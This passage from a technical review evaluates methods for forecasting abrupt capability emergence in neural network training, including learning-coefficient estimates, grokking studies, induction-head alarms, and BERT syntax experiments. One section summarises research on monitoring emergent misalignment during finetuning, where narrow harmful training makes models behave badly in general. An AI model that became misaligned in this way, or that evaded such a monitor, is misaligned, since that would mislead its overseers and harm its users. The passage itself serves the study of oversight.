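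No theorem guarantees that any of these samplers works. The existing guarantees assume that the gradient doesn't grow too fast away from a minimum, and Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that this is false for deep linear networks.

#### A billion-parameter model

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) raise a more basic problem in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. They studied Pythia-1B, which has 154 public checkpoints, on the task of closing nested brackets. Under standard settings, SGLD moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so the resulting estimate described the surroundings of the trained model poorly. When localisation was strong enough to keep the predictions intact, the estimate reflected little except the pull towards the checkpoint.

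They therefore made small random changes to one attention head or MLP block at a time and kept within a region where the predictions barely changed. In that region the loss was almost exactly quadratic, and the LLC estimate came down to a count of curved directions:

$$\hat\lambda \approx \frac12 \sum_i \frac{s\mu_i}{1+s\mu_i}$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the curvature in direction $i$, and $s$ depends on the temperature and the size of the random changes. A direction with $s\mu_i = 100$ contributes 0.495, and one with $s\mu_i = 0.01$ contributes 0.005. In Pythia-1B, the curvatures had no gap between steep and flat directions, so the count kept growing as $s$ increased. Even a perfect sampler's estimate would therefore depend on its settings.

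This result can be consistent with the finding that the LLC reveals boundaries that the Hessian misses. Hoogland and colleagues compared the LLC with the trace and the largest eigenvalues, which depend mostly on a few very steep directions. In the count by Ji and colleagues, a moderately steep direction contributes about as much as a very steep one. The whole range of curvatures may therefore contain most of the information in the LLC estimate.

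Ji and colleagues also tested whether this geometry reflects what the model's parts do. They used interventions to identify a circuit of 26 heads and MLP blocks that carries out the bracket task. They then compared, at every checkpoint, the geometry of each of the 144 heads and blocks with the effect of deleting it. Changes in a part's total curvature tracked changes in the effect of deleting it, with a median correlation of 0.51. But the correlation was 0.50 when they replaced that effect with the typical effect across the whole model, so most of the agreement is a trend that all the parts share. The count of curved directions was more specific to each part, but its correlation with the effect of deletion was only 0.09 for the 26 parts of the circuit, which are the ones that matter for monitoring.

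One result favours the standard estimator. SGLD estimates whose samples moved far from the checkpoint tracked when the model formed an internal record of the distance to the last unclosed bracket (a correlation of 0.46), while none of the local measures did. Such estimates may be useful even if they don't measure the LLC. The study covers one model and one artificial task, which the model learned gradually, so there was no abrupt transition to predict. Ji and colleagues report that other researchers have applied LLC-type methods to Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and to a 9-billion-parameter reward model, but that no one had independently established what the parts of models this large do.

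### Single heads and single tokens

A single LLC for a whole network doesn't separate the different things the network is learning. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) estimates the LLC for each attention head by letting the sampler change only that head's weights. It uses the same two-layer language model and five stages.

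The LLC curves of the heads started out similar and then separated. Clustering the complete curves by shape produced groups that matched the heads' functions in the trained model, with previous-token heads in one group, for example, and induction heads in another. In the second layer, heads that follow a simple rule, such as induction or matching brackets, had low LLCs. Heads that memorise common word sequences had higher LLCs, and the more sequences they memorised, the higher the LLC.

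An LLC can be read as an amount of information, which explains this pattern. By the volume formula, halving the permitted excess loss multiplies the volume by about $2^{-\lambda}$. With an LLC of 10, only about one in a thousand of the weight settings within the old limit are also within the new one, so specifying the weights to the new limit takes about 10 more bits. A head that stores many separate sequences needs more bits than one that follows a single rule.

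Wang and colleagues also varied the text used to measure the loss. The two induction heads had nearly the same LLC on ordinary text, but one had a much higher LLC than the other on computer code. They predicted that this head had specialised in the kinds of repetition common in code. When they deleted each head in turn, the model outputs that worsened most without this one did tend to involve punctuation and other syntax. The LLC therefore helped predict what a head does, but not when a transition will happen. Because the groups come from curves over the whole run, they also don't show whether the early part of a curve could predict what a head will later do.

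Susceptibilities go down to individual tokens. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced them in *Structural Inference*, borrowing the idea from physics, where a susceptibility describes how a material responds to an outside influence. For a head $C$ and a token $y$ that follows a text $x$, the susceptibility is

$$\chi^C_{xy} = -\,\mathrm{Cov}\big[\phi_C,\ \ell_{xy}(w) - L(w)\big]$$

The covariance is taken over random weights near the trained ones. $\phi_C$ is the rise in the overall loss when only head $C$'s weights move, $\ell_{xy}$ is the loss on the token, and $L$ is the average loss. If changes to the head that raise the overall loss also tend to make the token less likely, the susceptibility is negative, and the head probably helps to predict the token. A positive value suggests that the head makes the token harder to predict.

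In the two-layer model, each token in its context gets 16 such numbers, one per head. Baker and colleagues used them to distinguish the heads of the induction circuit in four seeds. *Embryology of a Language Model* then plotted the numbers as a map at four checkpoints, close to the ends of LM1, LM3, LM4 and LM5. As the circuit forms, the tokens that induction can predict move away from the rest. The maps also revealed a previously unnoticed group of space and line-break tokens, which appears to reflect a mechanism for counting spaces. However, a single direction accounts for 99% of the variation at step 900 and 95% at the end of training.

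Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, applied the method to Pythia-14M. They found clusters for hundreds of patterns in prose, mathematics and code, and report that the structure persists across model sizes. Researchers might some day be able to tell from changes in these clusters which ability is forming, which they can't tell from a plateau in the overall LLC. So far the published maps describe structure at checkpoints that researchers had already chosen, and no one has used them to forecast when an ability will appear.

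### Learning theory applied to grokking

Grokking looks like a natural case for the free energy argument. A network that has memorised its training data and one that has learned the general rule both have almost no training loss, so the LLC should determine which has the lower free energy.

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) develops this idea for two-layer networks that square their neurons' inputs and learn addition modulo $p$. In this account, the network moves from a memorising solution with a higher LLC to a generalising one with a lower LLC.

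For a network with $K$ hidden neurons, Cullen and colleagues derive an LLC of at most $pK/2$ for the memorising solution and $K(3p-1)/2$ for the generalising one. In their main experiment, with $p = 53$ and $K = 1{,}024$, these come to 27,136 and 80,896, so the generalising value is higher, contrary to the account. The two values aren't quite comparable, because the memorising formula treats the hidden layer as frozen and so ignores its weights. They also say that a trained network's LLC may be below the generalising value, for example if the network effectively uses fewer neurons. The formulas alone therefore don't establish that the generalising solution has the lower LLC.

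The experiments are better evidence. Averaged over 100 seeds, the LLC peaked after the network had memorised its training data, then fell as validation accuracy rose. Cullen and colleagues computed it from the training data alone, so in principle an observer could use it without test data.

The LLC peaked before accuracy jumped, so its peak may be a leading indicator. But the trace of the Hessian peaked at about the same time, so a standard curvature measure would have given the same warning. The two measures diverged only after the network had generalised, when the LLC kept falling and the curvature rose. Cullen and colleagues give no rule for recognising the peak during a run, and no lead times for individual seeds. Their final LLCs also grew in proportion to the number of hidden neurons, so a threshold from one network would not carry over to a wider one. They note that their theory covers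 which solution is favoured, but not when training reaches it.

In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (2025) proposed that the time between memorising and grokking depends exponentially on the change in free energy between the two. The idea comes from chemistry, where the time a reaction takes depends exponentially on an energy. To test it, Lakkapragada trained 500 small networks on addition modulo 53, but only 168 of them grokked.

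Among those, the logarithm of the delay had a consistent negative slope against the change in free energy, though the fit explained little of the variation. Lakkapragada takes this as support, but the paper's formula implies a positive slope. The paper is also inconsistent about the sign of the free energy change, so even the direction of the result is hard to interpret. In a second test, on 60 very small networks that pass through several transitions, the slope was positive, and it changed sign when Lakkapragada detected the transitions differently.

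Even a close fit would not have given a forecast, because the calculation requires the LLC after grokking. Also, the speed of a chemical reaction depends on the height of the barrier between the starting and end states, and the difference between those states does not determine it. Lakkapragada leaves estimating such barriers to future work. The analysis also left out the 332 networks that never grokked. Comparing their LLCs after memorisation with those of the other 168 might have shown whether the LLC can predict which runs will grok.

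## Forecasting individual runs from an early circuit

The formula of Aoyama and colleagues gives the same formation time for every run with the same batch and context size, so it can't predict which seeds will be faster. Gunner Levi Howe tries to do this in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* by watching for the previous-token head, the first half of the induction circuit. The paper comes closest so far to a full forecast because it gives error ranges for its predictions, counts false alarms on runs where the ability can't form, and fixes its rules before testing them on new runs.

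It is also a single-author preprint, dated July 2026, and Howe ran everything on one consumer graphics card. Unlike Aoyama and colleagues' formula, Howe's work has not been peer reviewed. As of early October 2026, there appears to be no independent replication or published criticism. Howe pre-registered the predictions, which means writing them down before the data existed, but the only record of this is the commit history of Howe's own public repository. In the paper's favour, it lists its failures, including four cases in which a result met a criterion Howe had set in advance for abandoning an idea, as well as its successes.

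### How the scoring works

An event occurs when a behavioural measure first crosses a fixed level. The forecaster has access to the log of a run up to the present and may raise one alarm. An alarm after the event gets no credit for lead time, and an event without an alarm counts as a miss. Howe chooses thresholds using only training runs and allows alarms on at most 5% of the runs in which the event never occurs.

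Some runs without a transition stopped too early and would have had one later, so an alarm on them isn't really false. Others learned the wrong structure. Howe adds capability-blocked runs, which give the most reliable count of false alarms because the ability cannot form in them.

Every forecaster gets two scores, lead time and rank correlation. Rank correlation measures how closely the order of the alarms matches the order of the events, and is 1 when the orders agree exactly. A rule that raises its alarm only as the event happens can score close to 1, so a high correlation alone doesn't show that the rule gives any advance warning.

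### What survived on 466 grokking runs

Howe first tried the scoring on 466 existing grokking runs, some with transformers learning modular arithmetic and others with small networks classifying MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Howe had intervened in training in many of these runs, which changed the time of grokking by a factor of up to about 100.

*Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (Howe, 2026) describes some of these interventions. Howe trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 97 with an extra loss term that pulled together the hidden representations of input pairs in the same group. When the groups followed the true answer, 22 of 30 runs generalised within 50,000 epochs. When they followed $a-b$, which needs the same waves as addition, 14 of 15 did. With random groups of the same sizes, none of 20 did.

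The extra loss term also made the weights two to three times larger overall. To check whether this mattered, Howe recorded how the weight norm changed in 15 runs with the true groups and forced ordinary runs through the same sequence of norms. None of them generalised, not even the one that copied a run that had grokked early. The weight norm is usually a good predictor of when these networks grok, but here two runs could have the same norm at every step and only one would generalise.

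This is why the forecasters tuned to avoid false alarms failed. On the digit classifiers, a forecaster that combined several features gave a median lead of 10,400 steps on new seeds, about 60% of the delay between memorising and generalising, with no false alarms on runs that had learned the wrong structure. On fresh runs with pre-registered predictions, the lead was 18,000 steps, against a target of 5,200. Howe then fitted the forecasters to ordinary runs only and tested them on runs with interventions. The weight norm's median lead fell to zero, and the combined forecaster also collapsed. The features that had prevented false alarms mostly described what a normal run looks like, and the interventions changed those features.

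After the change, a probe of the network's representations alone still gave 4,400 to 16,400 steps of warning, but it raised too many false alarms wherever failed runs resembled successful ones. Howe got the best compromise by requiring both a positive probe and a weight norm in the range where grokking is possible. That range came from earlier experiments, not from a fit to these runs. The combination gave 12,400 steps of warning and had no misses. Thresholds fitted on arithmetic didn't work on digits, or vice versa.

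In the modular-arithmetic runs, no forecaster stayed under the 5% cap. Some blocked runs formed the right structure without generalising, and showed stronger signs of progress than successful runs did before generalising. Howe's companion paper reports that structure forms before generalisation and predicts it. Both findings can hold, because a signal that precedes every success is still a poor warning if it also appears in failed runs.

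The most striking failure was a spectral probe that did not need to know the right answers. In validation it had a lead of 34,200 steps, the longest in the paper. In the pre-registered confirmation test it raised false alarms on fresh failed runs, and it was mostly detecting whether Howe had intervened in a run. Xu's controls without weight decay carry the same risk. Howe gives the full protocol for this half of the work only in the repository, so it is harder to judge from the paper than the half on language models.

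### Thirty seeds and fifteen blocked runs

For the language-model half, Howe trained 45 small transformers on an invented language in which each token influences the next and stretches of text repeat at varying distances. The distances vary because a network in an early trial could copy by learning a fixed offset, without any induction circuit.

Thirty of the networks had two layers and differed only in seed. The other 15 were blocked from forming the circuit. Ten of these trained on the same language without repetition, so copying could not help, and five had only one layer, which is too few for the circuit. The event being forecast was a copying advantage of at least 2 nats on repeated random sequences at two consecutive evaluations. A gain of 2 nats means giving the right token about 7.4 times as much probability.

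In the 30 normal runs, the event came between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarm was a previous-token score of at least 0.10 in the first layer:

| Signal | Rank correlation with the event | Median lead |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token score reaches 0.10 | 0.977 | 975 steps (range 825 to 1,125) |
| Loss falls below 2.077 | 0.977 | 50 steps (minimum −25) |
| Slight early rise in copying | −0.03 | not useful for timing |

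Howe chose the loss threshold after seeing the results, so the loss curve did about as well as it could. It ranked the seeds as well as the early circuit did, but only because the loss fell while the transition was already happening.

A lead of 975 steps is about 15% of the time to the event. The simplest alternative is to guess the same step for every seed, which can be done before training. The best such guess, chosen with hindsight, is about step 6,500, and it would be wrong by at most about 900 steps. The alarm reduces the largest error to about 150 steps, but it comes only after about 85% of the time to the event has passed.

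None of the 15 blocked runs set off the alarm. This surprised Howe, who had expected previous-token heads to form in the runs without repetition and cause false alarms. They didn't form because a network can predict this language from the current token alone, so attending to the previous token helps only where text repeats. The result also raises doubt about whether forming the previous-token head early causes induction to form early. Repetition favors both halves of the circuit, and a run that learns faster in general would form both sooner. Howe never delayed the previous-token head on its own to see whether induction then came later. In the handwritten-character task of Singh and colleagues, supplying a perfect previous-token pattern from the start did not remove the plateau.

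### Intervals and blind tests

Howe turned the alarm into an interval with split-conformal calibration, which uses past forecast errors to set the error bar for new predictions. The forecast is the alarm step plus 975, and the errors on the first 15 seeds determine how wide the interval must be to cover about 90% of new runs. With only 15 calibration runs, the standard method uses the largest error. The resulting intervals were about 300 steps wide and contained the event in all 15 remaining seeds. This is decent but not strong evidence, since a method whose true coverage was 82% would also get 15 out of 15 about one time in twenty. Howe also concedes that the calibration seeds were not blind.

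The next two tests were. Howe froze the rule that the event comes 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm, set a pass mark of 7 out of 10 for the first test, and then trained new networks:

- With a wider network (320 dimensions instead of 256) and less repetition, the interval contained the event in 10 of 10 runs, and none of 3 blocked runs set off the alarm.
- With a new language, it contained the event in 9 of 10 runs, again with no false alarms on 3 blocked runs.

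The "entirely different language" in the abstract came from the same generator with another random table of which tokens follow which, so it is less different than it sounds.

### A language built to fool the signal

The blocked runs had been easy to forecast because previous-token heads were useless in them. Howe therefore built a trap language, in which the previous token helps predict the next one even when nothing repeats. Previous-token heads are useful in this language whether or not the network can ever learn induction.

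The bare rule raised a false alarm in all 10 blocked runs, at steps 650 to 4,400. The early rise in copying was also unreliable alone, briefly firing too soon in 2 of 10 runs. Before the runs, Howe had written down a combined rule that required both signals at the same evaluation. Under this rule, no blocked run in the trap language raised an alarm, and neither did the 10 blocked runs without repetition in the original language. In the 10 normal trap runs, the combined signal ranked the events perfectly, with a median lead of 1,900 steps.

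The repair works, but Howe's explanation for it is incomplete. Howe says that an anchor should be "composed from mechanism", yet one of the repaired anchor's two parts measures behaviour. In the trap language the previous-token head forms early for unrelated reasons, so the anchor's information about timing presumably comes mostly from the behavioural part. That part had almost no relation to timing in the original language (−0.03). The paper doesn't explain why it became informative, and ten seeds are too few to settle the question.

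Across all the language-model experiments, the combined signal raised no alarm on any of the 33 blocked runs. Howe calls the false-alarm rate "certified", but a true rate of nearly 9% would still give no false alarms in 33 runs about one time in twenty. Every blocked run also differed from the normal ones in its data or architecture. A harder test would use settings where induction only sometimes forms, such as Dong's training mix with 28% repeated passages.

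### A ratio instead of a fixed offset

The 975-step offset held in two blind tests, so Howe looked for conditions under which it would fail. Halving the learning rate made the gap between alarm and event 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. A fixed offset therefore works only while the overall speed of training stays the same.

What stayed nearly constant was the ratio. In 80 runs covering both kinds of language and all the settings, the alarm came at a median of 84.3% of the time to the event, and always between 74% and 90%. Turned around, the event comes at about 1.19 times the alarm step. Howe froze an interval that spans the full range of those runs:

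$$1.11\,t_{\text{alarm}} \;\le\; t_{\text{event}} \;\le\; 1.36\,t_{\text{alarm}}$$

If the alarm sounds at step 5,000, the best guess for the event is about step 5,950, with an interval from 5,550 to 6,800. In a blind test at a learning rate that no earlier run had used, the event fell within the interval in all 5 runs, at 1.16 to 1.23 times the alarm step.

That result is weaker than it looks, because five out of five is compatible with a true coverage of 55% and the interval is wide. The interval's upper end is 1.23 times its lower end, while the slowest of the 30 original seeds took only 1.31 times as long as the fastest. For a developer who has already done a few runs at the same settings, the ratio rule is barely more precise than assuming the next run will take about as long as the earlier ones. The rule helps when the settings change and the old timings no longer apply.

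Nobody knows why the ratio should be about 0.84. Howe suggests that induction competes with other learnable patterns for the gradient. A more ordinary possibility is that a lower learning rate or smaller batch slows everything down by a similar factor, in which case many pairs of milestones would keep a constant ratio. Still, the rule is more useful than Xu's power law for the commutator defect, because Howe's warning signal comes earlier or later when the event does.

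### Public checkpoints of Pythia and OLMo

Howe also looked for the same order of events in models trained by others. In five Pythia models with 70 to 410 million parameters, copying was absent at 1.07 billion tokens (an advantage of 0.022 nats), and the best induction score was 0.019, but the previous-token score had already reached 0.37. By the next public checkpoint, at 2.1 billion tokens, the advantage was 9.7 nats and the induction score 0.93. The order was the same in both generations of OLMo, for which Howe had frozen the thresholds in advance:

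| Models | Previous-token head present, copying below 2 nats | Copying present by |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia (five models) | 1.07 billion tokens | 2.1 billion |
| OLMo, first generation | 8 billion | 12 billion |
| OLMo, second generation | 1 billion | 21 billion |

The independent timings in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* agree with the Pythia window. The paper's main milestone for Pythia's 1-billion-parameter model, three strong induction heads, comes at about 6 billion tokens, but a separate calibration table shows a strong head earlier. At 1.07 billion tokens, the model's eventual top induction head attended to the right token only 4 times as much as a uniform baseline. At step 1,000, or 2.1 billion tokens, the strongest head attended to the right token 125 times as much as the baseline.

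These checkpoints show little beyond the order of events. Howe writes that all five Pythia models jump at the same token count, but the checkpoints only show that they jump within the same interval, over which the token count doubles. Seeds that differed by a factor of 1.31, as in Howe's own runs, could look identical. The checkpoints may even be evidence against the ratio rule. Howe reports that the alarm came one to eight checkpoints before the event. Pythia's early public checkpoints double in step number, so if Howe used all of them, eight checkpoints before step 1,000 is step 4, when the network has hardly begun to learn.

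#### The gap to the batch-and-context formula

The formula of Aoyama and colleagues makes a prediction for the same models. Pythia trained with 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens per step, which gives

$$574{,}000 \times 1024^{0.63} \times 2048^{0.38} \approx 574{,}000 \times 78.8 \times 18.1 \approx 0.82 \text{ billion tokens}$$

Aoyama and colleagues report about 4 billion tokens per 1,000 steps for the first OLMo. This is consistent with 2,048 sequences of 2,048 tokens per step, though other combinations are possible. With a batch size and sequence length of 2,048, the formula gives about 1.3 billion tokens.

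Both predictions are too early. Howe's Pythia event falls between 1.07 and 2.1 billion tokens, or 1.3 to 2.6 times the prediction. The lower end is within the formula's usual error, but Pythia was among the models used to fit it, so it should predict Pythia well. The OLMo event falls between 8 and 12 billion tokens, or 6 to 9 times the prediction.

Some of this gap comes from the definitions. The formula predicts when the prefix-matching score starts to rise, while Howe dates a large gain in copying, which comes later. At 8 billion tokens OLMo already had an advantage of 0.71 nats, so its rise had begun by then. However, in Pythia the change took less than one doubling of the token count. If OLMo changed as quickly, its rise began no earlier than about 4 billion tokens, still three times the prediction. Aoyama and colleagues also fitted a formula for copying accuracy. For these settings it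 gives at most about 1 billion tokens for Pythia and 1.4 billion for OLMo, so predicting copying behaviour instead of the heads' prefix-matching score doesn't close the gap.

A more likely cause is that the formula breaks down at large batches. Aoyama and colleagues observe that the number of updates before the heads form stops changing much beyond a batch size of 128, but in their formula it keeps falling. If it does level off, the number of tokens needed grows in proportion to the batch size, and the formula's predictions are too early for large-batch models like these. OLMo also has twice as many tokens per update as any model used to fit the formula. The learning rate, which the formula leaves out, could add to the error.

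Aoyama and colleagues left OLMo out because they thought its first checkpoint, at 4 billion tokens, probably came after the transition. Howe's measurements suggest that the checkpoint came before copying was established. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* can't settle the question because it probably studied a different run, in which OLMo trained on only 2 billion tokens per 1,000 steps. It is also inconsistent about when the first strong induction head appeared. Its text gives about 10 billion tokens, but one of its tables implies 2 billion.

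#### Public runs with different seeds

Some Pythia models have been trained from 10 random initialisations, a partial exception to Howe's argument that public models can't test forecasts for individual seeds because each configuration has only one run. *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026) uses these models, at several sizes, to study the task of completing a repeated string of numbers. Some seeds learned it early, some late and some never, and larger models learned it sooner on average. In one 410-million-parameter model, the probability of the right token rose from near zero to about 0.6 in a short stretch of training. When the researchers copied the attention patterns of two heads from the network after the jump into the network before it, they recovered most of the gain.

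Some seeds never learn the task despite having the same settings as seeds that do, so they provide the controls that Howe's experiments lack. The checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, which is too coarse for intervals of 300 steps, but the other seeds learn the task at widely scattered times, so a coarse forecast might be enough. Someone could compute a previous-token alarm on these runs without training any new models.

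### Signals without a known precursor

Howe's method requires knowing which circuit forms first, and for most abilities nobody knows this. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) proposes a signal that requires no labels. Xu runs 2,000 test sequences through a model, collects one attention head's output for each, and calculates the participation ratio, which is roughly the number of directions the outputs spread over. The ratio is 1 if the outputs all point the same way and 10 if they spread evenly over ten directions. A high value means that the head's output depends on its input.

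In Pythia's 1-billion-parameter model, this number rose from 2.6 to 27 between 0.13 and 0.54 billion tokens for the eventual top induction head, well before that head attended to the right places. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* describes a 12-fold lead in tokens because its main checkpoints jump from 1.07 to 6.3 billion tokens. The true lead is probably no more than about fourfold, since the paper also lists a strong head at 2.1 billion.

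The signal was high at or before formation in all ten induction heads that the study followed across three models, but the study chose those heads because they ended up as induction heads. Heads in Pythia's first layer start training with a participation ratio of about 60, which then falls, and heads that only attend to the first token of the text also score highly. Xu therefore calls the signal a general indicator of specialisation and uses a separate test to identify what a head does. In a model with 51 million parameters, the relevant heads stood out at about step 800, when the ability also appeared. Xu sets no alarm threshold and tests no runs in which the circuit fails to form.

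In *From Density Matrices to Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, Hennick and Corlouer (2026) use ideas from physics to look for warnings of phase transitions. According to Howe, they derive a spectral quantity modelled on heat capacity, which peaks near phase transitions in physical systems, and apply it in four settings where networks change abruptly. Howe objects that they report no lead times, false-alarm rate, error ranges or comparison with simpler signals. Howe did not test their indicator, but given what happened to the 34,200-step probe, the missing evidence is a fair reason to withhold judgement.

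### The same scoring applied to misalignment

*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) applies similar scoring to emergent misalignment, which is closer to a safety problem. Emergent misalignment occurs when training a finished model on narrow bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, makes it behave badly in general. The paper tracks it in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

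Researchers found seven directions in each model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as honesty and power-seeking. Every 10 training steps, they measured how far the model had moved along each direction and used a small regression model to predict the rate of misaligned answers from the seven numbers. They fitted the regression on four datasets and tested it on three others. They counted a checkpoint as dangerous if more than 6% of the model's answers were misaligned.

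On 468 test checkpoints, the monitor missed 1.8% of the dangerous ones (about four) and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the safe ones (about five). One test dataset was designed to cause misalignment but didn't do so in these models, so it provided 12 natural controls. The monitor fired at or before the change in behaviour in 20 of the 24 dangerous runs. That count includes alarms raised at the same checkpoint as the change, so it doesn't show how much warning the monitor gives. The monitor is useful for deciding when to run a test of behaviour that takes more resources.

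The method again worked less well when the training recipe changed. Nghiem and colleagues mostly trained small add-on matrices and left the original weights fixed. When they trained all the weights, the overall movement reached its full size within 10 steps, so it no longer showed how far the misalignment had progressed. They advise that a monitor may need recalibrating after a change in architecture, update method or length of training.

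## Tests on BERT and on a 7-billion-parameter language model

The language-model forecasts in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* came from networks small enough for one person to train dozens of them. With larger models, researchers usually have a handful of runs, or only the public checkpoints of a single run. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained BERT, a 12-layer transformer that learns real English grammar. BERT was still small enough for them to alter its training and test whether an internal structure causes a later ability.

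### Attention that follows grammar

Chen and colleagues trained BERT by hiding 15% of the tokens in each text and having it predict them from the words on both sides.

Grammarians can draw a sentence as a tree in which every word except one depends on another word, its parent. In "Birds build ugly nests", the parent of "ugly" is "nests", the noun it modifies, and the parent of "nests" is "build", because "nests" is the verb's object. Earlier researchers had found that some attention heads specialise in one relation, such as linking adjectives to nouns or verbs to objects. Chen and colleagues call this specialisation syntactic attention structure.

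To score it, they guess, for each head, that a word's parent is whichever other word has the most attention to or from it. They check the guesses against the parse trees of 1,000 *Wall Street Journal* documents and pick the most accurate head for each relation. The unlabeled attachment score (UAS) is the share of all words whose parent the chosen head gets right. If a text had only 60 adjective links and 40 object links, and the best heads got 45 and 20 right, the UAS would be 65%.

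The score makes the model look somewhat better than it is, because each word's relation is given in advance and used to choose the right head. But computing the score requires only the current checkpoint and a set of parse trees, whereas the key frequencies in modular addition come from the finished network.

Chen and colleagues measured grammatical ability with BLiMP, a benchmark with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. One pair contrasts "These patients do respect themselves" with the same sentence ending in "himself". The model passes a pair if it assigns the correct sentence a higher probability, so random guessing scores 50%.

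### The order of events

In all three seeds, the loss dropped steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. UAS jumped as the drop began and then levelled off. BLiMP accuracy jumped later in the drop. Chen and colleagues call the two jumps the structure onset and the capabilities onset.

The jumps don't seem to come from how the scores were calculated. They remained when Chen and colleagues replaced UAS with the amount of attention on the correct word, and BLiMP accuracy with the relative probability of the correct sentence. They also remained when the horizontal axis showed how far the weights had moved instead of the number of training steps.

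To date an onset, Chen and colleagues look for the step $t$ at which a curve $f$ bends upwards most sharply:

$$\mathrm{break}(f,\Delta)=\arg\max_t\,\big[f(t+\Delta)-f(t)\big]-\big[f(t)-f(t-\Delta)\big]$$

If a score is 20, 22 and 45 at steps 15,000, 20,000 and 25,000, the bend at step 20,000 is 23 − 2 = 21. An observer can see a bend only $\Delta$ steps after it happens, and can't be sure it is the sharpest until the run ends. Both onsets fall within the 10,000 steps of the loss drop, so a $\Delta$ of 5,000, as in Chen and colleagues' example, would take up at least half of the possible warning time.

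UAS is valuable for explaining why the loss dropped, but it gives little warning beyond the loss curve itself, since both changed together. The intrinsic dimension of BERT's representations, roughly the number of independent directions in which they vary, did change earlier. It fell steeply just before the structure onset and rose between the two onsets. Chen and colleagues used it to argue that the network first finds a simple strategy and then takes in more information, but they did not test it as a warning.

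### Suppressing and promoting the structure

To change the structure during training, Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{fill}} + \lambda \sum_{(i,j)} \gamma(x_i, x_j)$$

$L_{\text{fill}}$ is the ordinary gap-filling loss. The sum runs over pairs of words that the parse tree connects, and $\gamma$ is the largest attention weight that any head puts on the pair, summed over both directions. A positive $\lambda$ penalises attention between related words, and a negative one rewards it. The table gives averages over three seeds after 100,000 steps. That is about 13 billion tokens at the paper's batch size, though the paper gives 13 million, apparently by mistake. GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks, and the model gets further training on each task before it is tested.

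| Treatment of the structure | Gap-filling loss | GLUE score | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

When the structure was suppressed throughout training, neither onset clearly appeared. The suppressed networks still finished 17 points above chance on BLiMP, compared with 24 for normal networks, so they had learned most of the grammar some other way. Chen and colleagues' conclusion that the structure is necessary for grammatical ability is therefore too strong, though it does seem necessary for the abrupt jump.

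The timing evidence is better. Suppressing the structure for different lengths of time moved the structure onset, and the capabilities onset still came after it. This goes further than Howe's experiments, which never delayed the previous-token head on its own. However, the penalty affects attention between all related words, whatever the heads use that attention for, and Chen and colleagues accept that the real cause could be something closely associated with the structure.

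Promoting the structure improved the loss early in training but made it much worse later, and it did not improve performance on BLiMP. In these runs, the capabilities onset came before UAS levelled off. Chen and colleagues take this to mean that the structure only has to reach some threshold.

Brief suppression helped slightly. Networks that Chen and colleagues released from the penalty at step 3,000 acquired the structure sooner and more strongly, and their loss was significantly lower at 100,000 steps, though the advantage faded with longer training. Longer suppression delayed and weakened the jump in UAS until it disappeared. Networks under permanent suppression had an early break in the loss at around step 6,000, when they apparently learned to use distant context instead of nearby grammar. Lifting the penalty during this break produced the worst models on every measure.

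So two networks with the same architecture and data can differ in whether they go through the transition at all, depending on what happened in the first few thousand steps. Chen and colleagues did not run a false-alarm test, but networks that missed the transition this way would be good controls for one, since nothing about their later training shows that the transition will not come.

### Twenty-five seeds

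Chen and colleagues also examined MultiBERTs, a public set of 25 BERT models trained with different random seeds. Models with a higher UAS were no better at BLiMP or at predicting masked words.

They report an $R^2$ of −317 for BLiMP and −2,821 for the loss, but a line fitted by least squares can't have a negative $R^2$ on the data it was fitted to, so these numbers don't show how weak the correlation is. With 25 models, a true correlation of 0.3 would usually go undetected, so the result rules out a strong link but not a modest one.

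The lack of correlation is compatible with the suppression experiments if a network needs only a certain amount of the structure. Presumably all 25 networks had enough and differed only in how much more they had. Such a precursor can show that an ability will appear without showing how strong it will be. This limits its use for safety, because a developer may care less about when an ability first appears than about whether the model will end up above some dangerous level.

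The 25 models provide no evidence about timing. Testing that would require comparing when UAS and BLiMP begin to rise across many seeds, as Howe did for copying. Only five of the MultiBERTs runs have intermediate checkpoints, and in those runs both measures had already risen by step 20,000, too early for the checkpoints to separate the two onsets. Chen and colleagues' three seeds are too few for this comparison.

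### Where models stop predicting human reading

People read unexpected words more slowly, so psychologists can predict reading times from a language model's surprisal, the negative log-probability it gives each word. During training, these predictions improve up to a point and then often get worse, even though the model keeps getting better at predicting text. Oh and Schuler had placed the peak at about 2 billion training tokens. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, suspected that the real cause of the peak was the formation of specialised attention heads.

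The study compared Pythia models with small GPT-2 models trained at several batch sizes. It dated each transition by the first checkpoint at which UAS or the prefix-matching score passed a threshold, a criterion that an observer could apply during a run. On three of four reading-time datasets, the peak came at about the same token count as the transition, across three orders of magnitude. The exception was MECO, an eye-tracking dataset with known errors.

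This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because changing the batch size may have shifted both events together. Models with one layer also got worse at predicting reading times, although they can't form induction heads, which is evidence against induction heads being the whole cause. Models with no attention layers did not get worse.

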